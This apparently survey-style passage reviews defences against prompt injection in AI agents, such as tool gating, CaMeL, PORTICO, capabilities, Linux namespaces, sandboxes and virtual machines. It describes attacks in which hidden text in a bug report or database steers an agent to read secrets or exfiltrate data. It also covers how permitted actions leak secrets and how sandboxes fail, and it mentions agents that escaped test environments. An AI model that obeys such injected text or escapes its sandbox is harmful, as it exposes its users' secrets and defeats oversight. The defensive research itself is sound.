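*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) presents Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a method that controls which tools the agent can see. It requires a written contract for every tool. The contract lists the facts that must hold before the tool can run, the facts that its use establishes, its risk level and any authorisation it requires.

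Let *s* be the set of facts established so far, *R* the facts a tool needs in order to run, and *A* its required authorisations. A medium- or high-risk tool becomes visible only if both *R* and *A* are subsets of *s*, and only if the tool is the next step on the best path to the goal. The best path is the one with the lowest score:

score = total cost of the steps + λ × total risk of the steps

Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and λ is the weight the operator gives to avoiding risk. In the main experiments each step has a base score of 1 and λ is 2, so a low-risk step scores 1 and a high-risk step scores 9. The system will therefore take a fairly long detour to avoid a dangerous tool.

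If the user asks for a reply to an email, for example, the system hides the sending tool until a trusted step confirms the recipient. The tool stays hidden throughout if the user only wants a summary. When no trusted step can supply a missing authorisation, the system stops and asks for help.

Iyer and Babu wrote 182 tasks for a registry of about 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before the agent was authorised to use it, and they attacked each of these with three differently worded injections. A simple program stood in for the model and obeyed an injection whenever the tool it called for was visible. When every tool was visible, all the attacks succeeded. An earlier filter that considered only whether a tool was necessary let 25% through. The new method let none through, and the agent still completed every ordinary task. With a low λ of 0.5, however, the system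 blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a dangerous tool.

Seven commercially hosted models gave the same result, with attacks falling from 25% to zero for each. This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the 25% corresponds to the 20 of the 80 tasks that Iyer and Babu designed with a shortcut through a dangerous tool, and a model can't call a tool that isn't available. They acknowledge that they wrote all the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves and still need to test the method on an independent benchmark.

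The method also depends on where authorisations come from. When the researchers allowed injected text to forge them, the success rate went back up to 25%. In their benchmark, reading a file can establish approval to delete it. They require that approval to come from verified metadata or an explicit user action, not from the file's text, but a real product would have to enforce that distinction. Coding agents pose another problem, because hiding tools works well when sending, deleting and reading are separate tools, but much less well when one shell tool can do all three.

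### Mandatory access control for agents

Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAgent, doesn't have to work out the minimal set of permissions for each task. It borrows from SELinux and applies general rules about where information may flow. It gives every tool five labels: what the tool acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; how private the results are; and whether the results are trustworthy. As the agent works, SEAgent records the flow of information between tools, databases and other agents in a graph, which it checks against its rules before each tool call.

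One rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive write or execute operations once the agent has received unverified outside information. Another blocks the email tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context at the end of each round, and a separate memory component brings back earlier material with a record of its origin.

On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office-style tasks with injected instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. No attack succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent either, a benchmark with 80 tools where success rates against the unprotected agent ranged from about 7% to 80% depending on the attack. On a separate benchmark of 214 harmless tasks, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled "unverified".

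A coding agent would probably run into many more. The bug report is unverified outside information, and fixing the bug means writing to a file. SEAgent's rule blocks the fix if the developer labels file edits as moderately sensitive, but allows sabotage as well as the fix if the label is "low". The developer could have SEAgent ask for approval and then permanently allow the pattern, but poisoned bug reports would fit the same pattern.

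SEAgent also departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, because it allows any action that no rule covers. Its perfect scores therefore depend on correct labels and on rules that anticipate the attack. A model proposed the labels in the experiments, and people corrected them.

### When a model writes the policy

Writing rules for every task by hand would be impractical, so several systems have the agent's own model write them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that such systems usually don't validate the model's translation of a request into formal rules. Enforcement code that works correctly may therefore enforce the wrong rules.

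In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested four defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware. In one defence, Progent, the model writes a list of permitted actions after reading the user's request and updates it as the work goes on. Attacks succeeded in 4.85% of trials with Progent, down from 16.66% with no defence, and at least one attack succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. The policies were also too strict. They blocked between 25% and 77% of the write operations that agents attempted under attack, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%.

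In the two model families that Xu and colleagues compared by size, attacks on Progent succeeded more often as the models grew. The larger models were more likely to follow injected instructions, and the policies they wrote did not offset this. The largest model had only 35 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial models.

Xu and colleagues' alternative, CapLite, derives its policy from tool descriptions by fixed rules. The model must commit to all write operations before it reads any outside text, and CapLite's code rejects any recipient, amount or destination that the user didn't state or confirm. No attack succeeded in 13,935 trials. But agents with CapLite completed only 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for undefended agents, mostly because the small models were bad at planning everything in advance. The design would suit bug fixing poorly,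 since the developer can't name the lines to change before the agent has read the code.

Errors in model-written rules can be hard to spot. In experiments reported in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model translated written policies directly into a formal rule language. For 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something, the translation failed to forbid it, although the code could be valid. Another common error turned a rule about the nurse assigned to a patient into a rule about all nurses.

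In at least some tests, models are better at judging one concrete action than at writing rules in advance. *SkillScope* (2026) reports about 93% precision and recall for a system that decides whether an action exceeds what a task needs. *SudoBench* (2026), which pairs each authorised request with an unauthorised one, is less encouraging. On injection tests where models were told the source of each instruction, they handled both requests correctly in only 49.6% of pairs. They refused 91.2% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 58.0% of the authorised ones.

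Limiting what a model can grant therefore matters more than whether the model helps to write the policy. In Progent, a mistake by the model becomes part of the policy. IntentCap also uses a model, to draft leases, but a mistaken draft can't exceed the authority that the user has given.

Training can also make an agent less likely to use authority it doesn't need. Tu and Tu trained a small model on 1,500 tasks with penalties for using excess authority, and the share of test runs in which it did so fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They reported full test results only for the best of three training runs. The other two did noticeably worse on a preliminary test. They present the training as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes, not a replacement.

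### Agent accounts in Windows

The agent workspace in Windows uses the older method of giving each agent a separate account. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the workspace as a separate session with its own desktop. The agent works there while the user keeps working in the ordinary session, and the agent has only a limited view of the user's desktop. The feature is off by default and only an administrator can switch it on.

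An agent in the workspace starts with little access to the user's home directory. It can request read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the December 2025 preview, the user could choose for each agent to always allow this access, be asked every time or never allow it. The agent can also use apps installed for everyone on the machine and any folder open to all accounts.

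In the running example, this would stop the agent's account from reading the cloud key without further permission, because the key is in another part of the home directory. But if the developer keeps the project in Documents, the agent gets the project's own passwords and every other project stored there. Microsoft says an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Access to six whole folders falls well short of that, and the account's limits don't depend on the task.

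The design was still changing in June 2026, when Microsoft announced more built-in identity and isolation features for agents, including Microsoft Execution Containers. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) said the details of how these features would appear in Windows 11 were vague.

### Whose identity the agent uses

The separate account is one way to give an agent its own identity instead of letting it borrow its user's. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore "the unit of accountability". A coding agent in a developer's account is not a principal in this sense. The system can't give it fewer rights than the developer has, and the logs record its actions as the developer's.

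An agent with its own identity can have its own permissions, which an administrator can revoke without locking out the user. Microsoft compares sharing a file with an agent account to sharing it with a relative or colleague who uses the same computer. Separate identities also let investigators tell whether the user or the agent deleted something.

Borrowing the user's identity is easier because the agent can immediately use everything the user has set up. It is also hard to avoid outside the laptop. An agent may have a separate Windows account, but if it signs in to a code-hosting site with the developer's token, the site treats it as the developer. In October 2025, Microsoft listed support for its online identity services as "coming soon".

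A separate identity doesn't guarantee narrow permissions either. Noyan notes that many companies give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering everything its role might need. In Noyan's tests, limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the permissions, weighted by risk, and adding the task classifier raised this to 84.4%. Those figures include permissions the classifier wrongly withheld, so they overstate the benefit, but they suggest most of the unnecessary access lies within the role.

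An agent that serves several people may hold rights that some of them lack, so a user could get it to do something the user isn't allowed to do. Microsoft's principles rule this out by requiring that an agent never have more rights than the person who started it. They don't settle how much of that person's authority to pass on. If the developer's bug appears only in the cloud, the agent needs access to the cloud account, and the developer has to choose between lending it the existing key and arranging something narrower, such as a short-lived token.

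## Capabilities and the confused deputy

In the 1970s, a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, destroyed the company's billing records. Nobody had broken into the machine, and the compiler's code did what its programmers intended. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy used the incident to argue that operating systems should grant permissions differently. Much the same fault occurs when an AI agent acts on a stranger's text.

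### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept its compiler in a system folder named SYSX. Any user could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write to a statistics file in SYSX. They gave it a licence to write to any file in that folder, which also held the billing file.

The accident took four steps:

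1. A user ran the compiler and gave the name of the billing file as the place for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy could not find a good check to add to the compiler. Refusing every file outside the user's own folder would have blocked legitimate uses, and refusing everything in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that folder. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code for debugging output had been correct until someone gave the compiler its licence, so reading that code would not have revealed a mistake.

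An access-control list, which records who may do what to each file, doesn't solve the problem either. Even if the billing file's list excludes the compiler, the compiler still has to write to the statistics file, so a user can name that file instead and ruin the statistics. The system can check the list to see whether the compiler may write to a file, but it can't tell whether the compiler is acting for itself or for the user, because the request contains only the file name and the compiler's identity.

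Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. That would have protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

### Permission that comes with the name

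Hardy's preferred solution was the capability. The compiler would start with a capability to the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability to some other file. The compiler would write statistics using its own capability and debugging output using the user's. A user without a capability to the billing file could not give the compiler one.

When a system looks up permission by name, the name and the permission can come from different parties. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name and the compiler supplied the permission. A capability combines the two, so whoever chooses the file must already have access to it.

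Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966, and later researchers developed the idea into the object-capability model. In this model, a system consists of objects that can affect one another only by sending messages along references. An object can get a reference to another object in four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** it had the reference when the system started.
- **Parenthood:** it created the other object.
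- **Endowment:** its creator gave it the reference when creating it.
- **Introduction:** an object that holds references to both of them sends it one.

An object can gain access to something when another object passes it a reference, which is called an introduction. A user who hands the compiler an output file is making one. Knowing a file's name does not give an object access to it. An analyst can therefore follow the references to work out the most an object could reach, even if its code is unknown or malicious. An object can also pass on a weaker version of a reference it holds, such as a read-only one, but never a stronger version. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule, called attenuation, to agents that act for a chain of people and other agents.

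### Capsicum

Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues presented in 2010, brings capabilities to Unix and has been part of FreeBSD since version 9.0. It builds on file descriptors, the numbers the kernel gives a process when it opens files. The kernel looks up each number only in that process's own table of open files, so guessing another number gives the process no additional access.

On ordinary Unix, a process can get new file descriptors by opening any file its account has permission to use. Under Capsicum, a process that enters capability mode can no longer use global names such as file paths. It loses its account's permissions and can use only the descriptors it already holds and any that another process sends it. Each descriptor, including those for network connections, can have its own limits, such as read-only access. Neither the process nor any process it starts can leave capability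 mode.

*The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, reworks Hardy's example using file descriptors. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. The compiler has no ambient authority, so it can write only where the launcher allows.

In the running example, a launcher could open the project folder and start the agent's shell tool in capability mode with a descriptor for that folder. The tool could still open files inside the project. If the hidden passage in the bug report supplied the path of the cloud key, the kernel would block the tool from opening the key, even if the developer's account had permission to read it.

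### The agent as deputy

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy as a party that has a privilege and uses it because of a request from a party that lacks it. In the running example, the agent is the deputy. It can read the cloud key, but the stranger who filed the bug report can't. The hidden passage is the request, and the agent reads the key because of it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, to mean a logged-in user getting an agent to use rights that the user lacks. Checking the user's permissions would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop the stranger who wrote the bug report, who isn't logged in and whose request arrives in the same prompt as the developer's.

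In Hardy's compiler, one part writes statistics and another writes debugging output, so a programmer can give each part the right capability. An agent has no such parts, because the same model reads everything in the prompt and then chooses a tool and its arguments. Replacing the agent's ambient authority with a set of capabilities gives the model fewer options, but the same text still influences which one it chooses.

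### What capabilities leave open

Miller and colleagues argued in 2003 that capabilities are much better than access-control lists at avoiding confused deputies. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, defined the attack mathematically to test how far this claim holds. By their definition, a program is safe if every location the attacker wants to change ends up with the same value whatever the attacker does, or with a value the attacker could have written there directly.

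Capabilities provably stop the attack on Hardy's compiler, where the attacker chooses the file. They don't help when the deputy already holds a reference and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. In one example, a trusted program copies a value that the attacker controls into a protected location, much as a web server might pass hostile input to a database. In another, the attacker controls a yes-or-no value that determines which of two numbers the program writes.

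Capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack only if trusted code never holds a reference to anything sensitive that the attacker can't already change. Rajani and colleagues thought this restriction would make a programming language "useless for almost all practical purposes". It would also rule out the bug fix, because the developer wants the agent to change code that the stranger can't change, based on what the stranger wrote.

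*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for leaks. Its system gives each agent a grant that lists a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send data to. An agent can pass part of its grant to a helper but can't add to it. A monitor outside the model checks every action against the grant without looking at the content.

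If the grant allows an agent to post where outsiders can see, the monitor treats a harmless post and a post containing a secret as the same action, so it must permit both or neither. In tests on 45 attacked workflows, secrets leaked in 38 without the monitor and in 9 with it. All nine were code reviews in which the agent's job was to post a public comment. In a separate test, a filter that blocked any message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

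The developer's agent could leak secrets in the same way. If it is allowed to publish its fix, and the project folder contains a settings file with passwords, it can put the passwords in the published code using only the capabilities it was given.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that permitted actions can combine to do harm. An agent that is allowed to read an internal service, summarise what it finds and write a report can pass confidential information from the service into the report without breaking a rule at any step.

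Rajani and colleagues' own remedy was to track where each value came from (its provenance) and stop values influenced by the attacker from reaching protected locations. Some influence is legitimate, as when the size of a user's source file affects the bill for compiling it. They therefore let a programmer endorse a piece of code, which marks the influence as deliberate and exempts that code from the check.

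### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents CaMeL, which applies provenance tracking to agents. CaMeL also splits the agent between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text, as the programmer Simon Willison had earlier proposed.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting starts at three.

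1. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To extract the address, the program calls a quarantined model, which reads the messages but has no tools. It has to return a value of a set type, in this case an email address.
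4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python inspects the tags on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

If a message in the channel contains an instruction to delete files, the agent can't follow it, because the program has no step that deletes files. An attacker might still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The policy then determines whether an address from a chat channel may receive the message.

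Debenedetti and colleagues call the tags capabilities, but the tags only describe data, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense gives its holder access to something. The plan is closer to Hardy's solution because, like the compiler's code, it fixes which tool serves which purpose before any hostile text arrives.

### How well CaMeL works

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests, the defence eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the security results but show less favourable task performance.

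*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The adaptation may account for part of the gap. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL running on small open-weight models. CaMeL used about 93,700 tokens (units of text that a model processes) per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent.

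CaMeL's policies account for much of the lost performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but succeeded in only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as with policies off.

The analysis also shows how much protection the plan alone provides. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for that task. Two of these attacks still succeeded with policies off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions the file contained, as an ordinary agent would.

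Two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this type of attack outside what CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

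The smart-home attack described by Ji and colleagues resembles the payment case. A doctored message supplied the ID of the person to let in. A policy that refused IDs from messages would have kept out both the attacker and the daughter, whose ID was supposed to come from the same message.

### Repairs and extensions

Garby and colleagues found several flaws in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's tag when the program changes the variable, but an unchanged variable can also reveal the result of a test on secret data. An untrusted value can count as trusted once it is placed inside a longer piece of text. The interpreter also runs inside an untracked loop that retries failed plans, so an attacker could piece together a secret from repeated refusals.

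Their alternative is a small programming language for agents in which every operation carries the tags along. They proved that the tracking is sound and checked the proofs by computer. An agent written in this language did about as well on ordinary banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks again used the altered payment document, whose contents the agent had endorsed, as the task required.

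*Can CaMeLs Talk* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In the demonstration, which uses CaMeL for every agent, a coordinating agent gets a list of job applicants from a database agent and asks a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator puts the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treats the whole instruction as its user's request. An injection hidden in the database therefore reaches the messaging agent's planner as trusted text, and the planner adds a step that sends the applicants' data to an outsider.

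Sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels fixed this flaw. On the paper's benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used only CaMeL, and never with the separate channels. The flaw was real but rarely mattered on this benchmark. The fix also reduced the number of tasks completed, but less for the strongest models.

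Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks a plan before any tool runs. A policy might, for example, require approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeLoT maps every path the plan could take and looks for one that violates the policy. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planner so that the plan can be repaired. CaMeL would detect the problem only when it reached the forbidden step. Because CaMeLoT only approximates loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

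These checks don't stop untrusted data from determining which branch of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, where a plan may need a branch for dismissing cookie notices. The checker models in the study had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without also interfering with ordinary tasks.

### Lingering Authority: capabilities that expire

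CaMeL restricts how an agent uses data, but coding agents also often keep access after they have finished with it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this second problem with PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools that issues and revokes capabilities.

PORTICO requires a written contract for each task. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, which events end that extra access, and what it must never touch. A catalogue maps each tool call to the resource it would use and the effect it would have.

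In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry the change through to a second file:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
2. It tries to read a packaging note. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests access to the second file. The contract has a rule for this, so PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for that file, for particular effects and for the current grant.
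4. The agent reads and edits the second file through the handles.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the list of options the model sees.
6. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

The model can't extend its own access by what it writes. PORTICO ends a grant when tests it launched have passed, when the surrounding workflow moves on, or when a person revokes the access. It ignores the model's claims that a step is complete.

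Most of the experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model. In 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, an agent with full access broke the contract in every run. A fixed list of allowed tools reduced violations to 82% of runs, a simple sandbox to 86%, and PORTICO to zero. The contract that PORTICO enforced was also the standard for scoring the runs, which makes the zero less impressive.

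On 37 coding tasks, many of which required extra access partway through, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 each for the fixed list and the sandbox. Without the option to request access, the success rate fell to 21%, so a least-privilege policy that can't expand during a task would have been of little use on these tasks.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. After the relevant step ended, the non-revoking version let the agent reread a file in all ten trials, while PORTICO refused in all ten. Six other tests, covering file changes, project history and network connections, gave a model a hostile instruction to reuse old access. The non-revoking version allowed the reuse in all six and PORTICO in none. These trials show that revocation works as designed, but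 not how often attackers would benefit from leftover access.

PORTICO and all five alternatives finished all 14 tasks from real Python projects without a violation, so these results show only that the mechanism can work with real code. In further runs, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks and a version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to get it back.

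In the running example, the contract would have no rule for the cloud key, so the agent could not obtain a handle to it even if the hidden passage steered it to try. The passage could still influence what the agent wrote to any file with a live handle. PORTICO shortens the time in which a steered agent can misuse a file, but the agent is still a confused deputy during that time.

### What it costs

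Hardy found that systems built on capabilities from the start were usually smaller than systems built on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. Adding capabilities to an existing system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both approaches. Agents mostly run on existing systems, with tools that expect to open files by name.

A test suite that looks up its settings by path may fail in Capsicum's capability mode until someone rewrites it. CloudABI, a project that redesigned the environment for Unix programs around Capsicum, was deprecated by 2020 for lack of interest. PORTICO depends on a catalogue to identify what each shell command will do, and it refuses unfamiliar commands or asks a person to approve them. Its guarantees don't cover programs that reach the disk or network without going through the monitor. Zhao and colleagues propose a new operating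 system in which agents can't start arbitrary programs or open network connections at all. They describe an architecture but don't test an implementation, and existing coding tools would need extensive changes to run on it.

Someone also has to write the policies, and a small mistake can let attacks through or block legitimate work. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to a grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked perfectly. When they left out one necessary operation, the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

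Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads are the hardest to accommodate. Most benchmarks contain few of them, which favours systems that plan first. *Trident* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content. On *AgentDyn* (2026), which also requires planning along the way, defences built on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended model. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none. That paper's own system, GAAP, plans in several rounds, which recovered almost all the lost performance on AgentDojo.

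"Fix the newest bug" is a task of this kind. The developer could read the bug report before writing the contract, but that means doing some of the agent's work, and the developer still wouldn't see a passage that is invisible on the web page. The developer could instead endorse the report and let the agent plan from it, but then the attacker's instructions would also enter the plan.

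## Namespaces, sandboxes and virtual machines

The hidden passage in the bug report may steer the developer's agent, however carefully someone planned the agent's permissions. But the agent can reach the cloud key only if some name in its environment refers to that key. An operating system can remove the name by giving the agent's process a confined namespace, where a request for the key fails because the path doesn't exist.

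### chroot and Plan 9

Unix has had a crude form of this since 1979 in chroot, a system call that changes which folder a process treats as the top of the file tree. If a launcher sets the top to the project folder, a path that starts from the top can lead only into the project.

According to the Linux manual, chroot is not intended for security. It changes only one step in how the kernel looks up paths. A process keeps access to any files and directories it had already opened outside the new tree, and a process with administrator rights can escape. Chroot also leaves the network and other processes within reach. Linux maintainers know about these routes and leave them open, so chroot doesn't meet Russinovich's definition of a security boundary, even though many programs would never escape.

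Plan 9, an operating system that Bell Labs developed from the late 1980s, made private file trees central to its design. Programs used file names to reach almost everything, including the screen, the mouse and network connections, and each process could have its own table of what those names referred to. The window system used this to give every window its own screen and keyboard under the usual names. A program could write to the standard console name, and its text would appear in the right window without any special code. A user could also replace the local network folder with one from another computer, and programs would then connect through that computer.

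This is a pure form of redirection, because the program uses a familiar name and someone else decides what that name refers to. Plan 9's designers wanted it mainly for convenience, and a process could normally rearrange its own names. To confine a process, a launcher also had to stop it from attaching anything new, or the process could bring back what the launcher had left out.

### How Linux builds a private view of the files

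Linux took up the idea in 2002 and has extended it since. Each Linux namespace covers one kind of name, and four kinds matter most for agents:

- A mount namespace determines which folders and disks appear where in the file tree.
- A process namespace hides the processes outside it. This matters because a process can often read the environment variables of others in the same account, including any credentials in them.
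- A network namespace has its own network devices. A new one has no connection to the outside until someone adds one.
- A user namespace has its own account numbers. A process can be an administrator inside it and have no extra rights over the rest of the machine.

Bubblewrap, a small open-source launcher that both Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, combines these namespaces. A launcher of this kind could build a private view for the developer's agent as follows:

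1. It creates a user namespace, which gives it the rights it needs for the next steps without a real administrator's help.
2. It creates a mount namespace. Changes to the file tree in this namespace don't affect other programs.
3. It makes an empty folder in memory to serve as the top of the new tree.
4. It attaches existing folders to the new tree. System programs and libraries go in as read-only, and the project folder as writable.
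5. It attaches sensitive parts of the project a second time as read-only, or covers them with something empty.
6. It switches the process to the new tree and detaches the old one. With chroot, the old tree would still be attached.
7. It gives up its extra rights, blocks the process from ever gaining new ones, and starts the agent's command.

When the command tries to open the cloud key, the kernel searches the new tree and finds no such file. The developer's account still owns the key, and the file's permissions are unchanged, but the kernel never checks them.

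A launcher can also start with a read-only copy of the whole tree instead of an empty folder, then make only the project writable. This is much easier because compilers and test tools find their files in their usual places. Codex's bubblewrap mode works this way, according to a copy of the Codex documentation on Mintlify. The agent can't alter the developer's other files, but it can still read the cloud key.

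Some names in the file tree lead to a running service instead of a file, and these can defeat the isolation that namespaces provide. Docker is a widely used tool for running programs in containers, which package a program with its files and run it in its own namespaces. Programs control Docker through a socket, a connection point with a name in the file tree. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that adding this socket to an agent's container would give the agent full access to the user's environment.

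User namespaces also create a security risk, because they let ordinary programs use parts of the kernel that only administrators could use before, which gives attackers more code in which to find flaws. Ubuntu has restricted them by default since version 24.04, and this stops bubblewrap from working. Anthropic tells users to add an exception for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a setting that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, so a developer who follows it contains the agent but slightly weakens the machine's defence against everything else.

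### Filters on what a process may ask for

Namespaces determine which resources a process can refer to, but the process can still make hundreds of different requests to the kernel, known as system calls. Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, lets a launcher block the calls a program doesn't need, which leaves a compromised agent less kernel code to probe for flaws. The filter can check only the type of call and its numeric arguments. A file path is passed as a memory address, which the filter can't follow, so it can't distinguish a request to open the cloud key from a request to open a source file.

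Landlock, which joined the Linux kernel in 2021, fills that gap. A process gives the kernel a list of folders it may read or write, and the kernel enforces that list on the process and everything it starts. Landlock doesn't require administrator rights, and a process can add restrictions but never remove them. Unlike a private mount namespace, Landlock leaves the cloud key's name in place but blocks the process from opening the file. Newer versions also restrict ordinary TCP connections by port, along with signals and some local sockets. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that these restrictions don't cover every kind of network traffic. A sandbox that relies on Landlock therefore needs something else for the rest.

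On a Mac, agents use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. The launcher writes a profile of what the process may do with files, the network and other parts of the system, and the kernel enforces it on the process and its descendants. Codex writes a new profile to match the user's settings. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, Seatbelt has no rule for allowing one website and blocking another, so Microsoft suggests sending traffic through a proxy, a separate program that checks each destination. Anthropic's sandbox uses such a proxy on the Mac.

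### What has to fail before an agent gets out

Namespaces, seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt all depend on the kernel that the agent's programs call. An attacker who finds a flaw in a part of that kernel the sandbox leaves open may get past all of them at once. Anthropic acknowledges this about its own sandbox and recommends a separate kernel where the risk is too great. Microsoft leaves Windows Server Containers off its list of security boundaries for the same reason.

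gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that receives the agent's requests and handles most of them itself, passing only a limited set to the real kernel. To reach the host, an attacker normally has to take over gVisor's kernel first and then find a flaw in the real one using what gVisor leaves open. The drawback is that some build tools run slowly or depend on details that gVisor doesn't reproduce.

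A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel, and a hypervisor uses the processor's hardware support to isolate it from the host. An agent that takes over the VM's kernel is still confined to the VM. To escape, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the few services the hypervisor offers, such as virtual disks and shared folders. Docker relies on this isolation so completely that it gives agents administrator rights within their VMs. MicroVMs, such as Amazon's Firecracker, keep the separate kernel but leave out most of the virtual hardware so that they start quickly.

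The 2026 cases of agents leaving their test environments suggest that more capable models need stronger isolation. Microsoft cites models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason for adding microVMs.

Sandboxes that isolate more strongly than bubblewrap take longer to start. Wang and Zheng's comparison gives startup times of roughly 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container without administrator rights. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so starting a fresh environment for each one would cause noticeable delays. Products that use VMs can avoid most of this delay by keeping one VM running for the whole session.

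Isolation can also fail in the components built around the kernel or hypervisor. Anthropic found that the standard isolation tools held up in all its products, while the flaws appeared in the parts its own engineers had built around them. Even strong isolation does not protect files that are shared with the agent. If a developer shares their entire home directory with a virtual machine, the agent can read a cloud key stored there without escaping the machine. A simple bubblewrap sandbox that leaves out the home directory keeps the key out of the agent's reach.

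### What each design lets an agent reach

The six designs differ more in their defaults than their makers' similar descriptions of sandboxes suggest. The table describes local use. Its rows for Claude Code and Copilot apply only once the user or an administrator has turned on the sandbox, which is off by default.

| Design | Reading | Writing | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Almost the whole computer | The project and a temporary folder | New destinations need approval |
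| Codex | Almost the whole computer | The project and temporary folders, except a few protected subfolders | Off |
| GitHub Copilot's command-line sandbox | The project's repository and selected system and developer-tool folders | The working folder, the repository's history, temporary folders and some caches | Internet on, local network off |
| Docker Sandboxes | The project and the VM's own files | The same | Only destinations that a rule allows |
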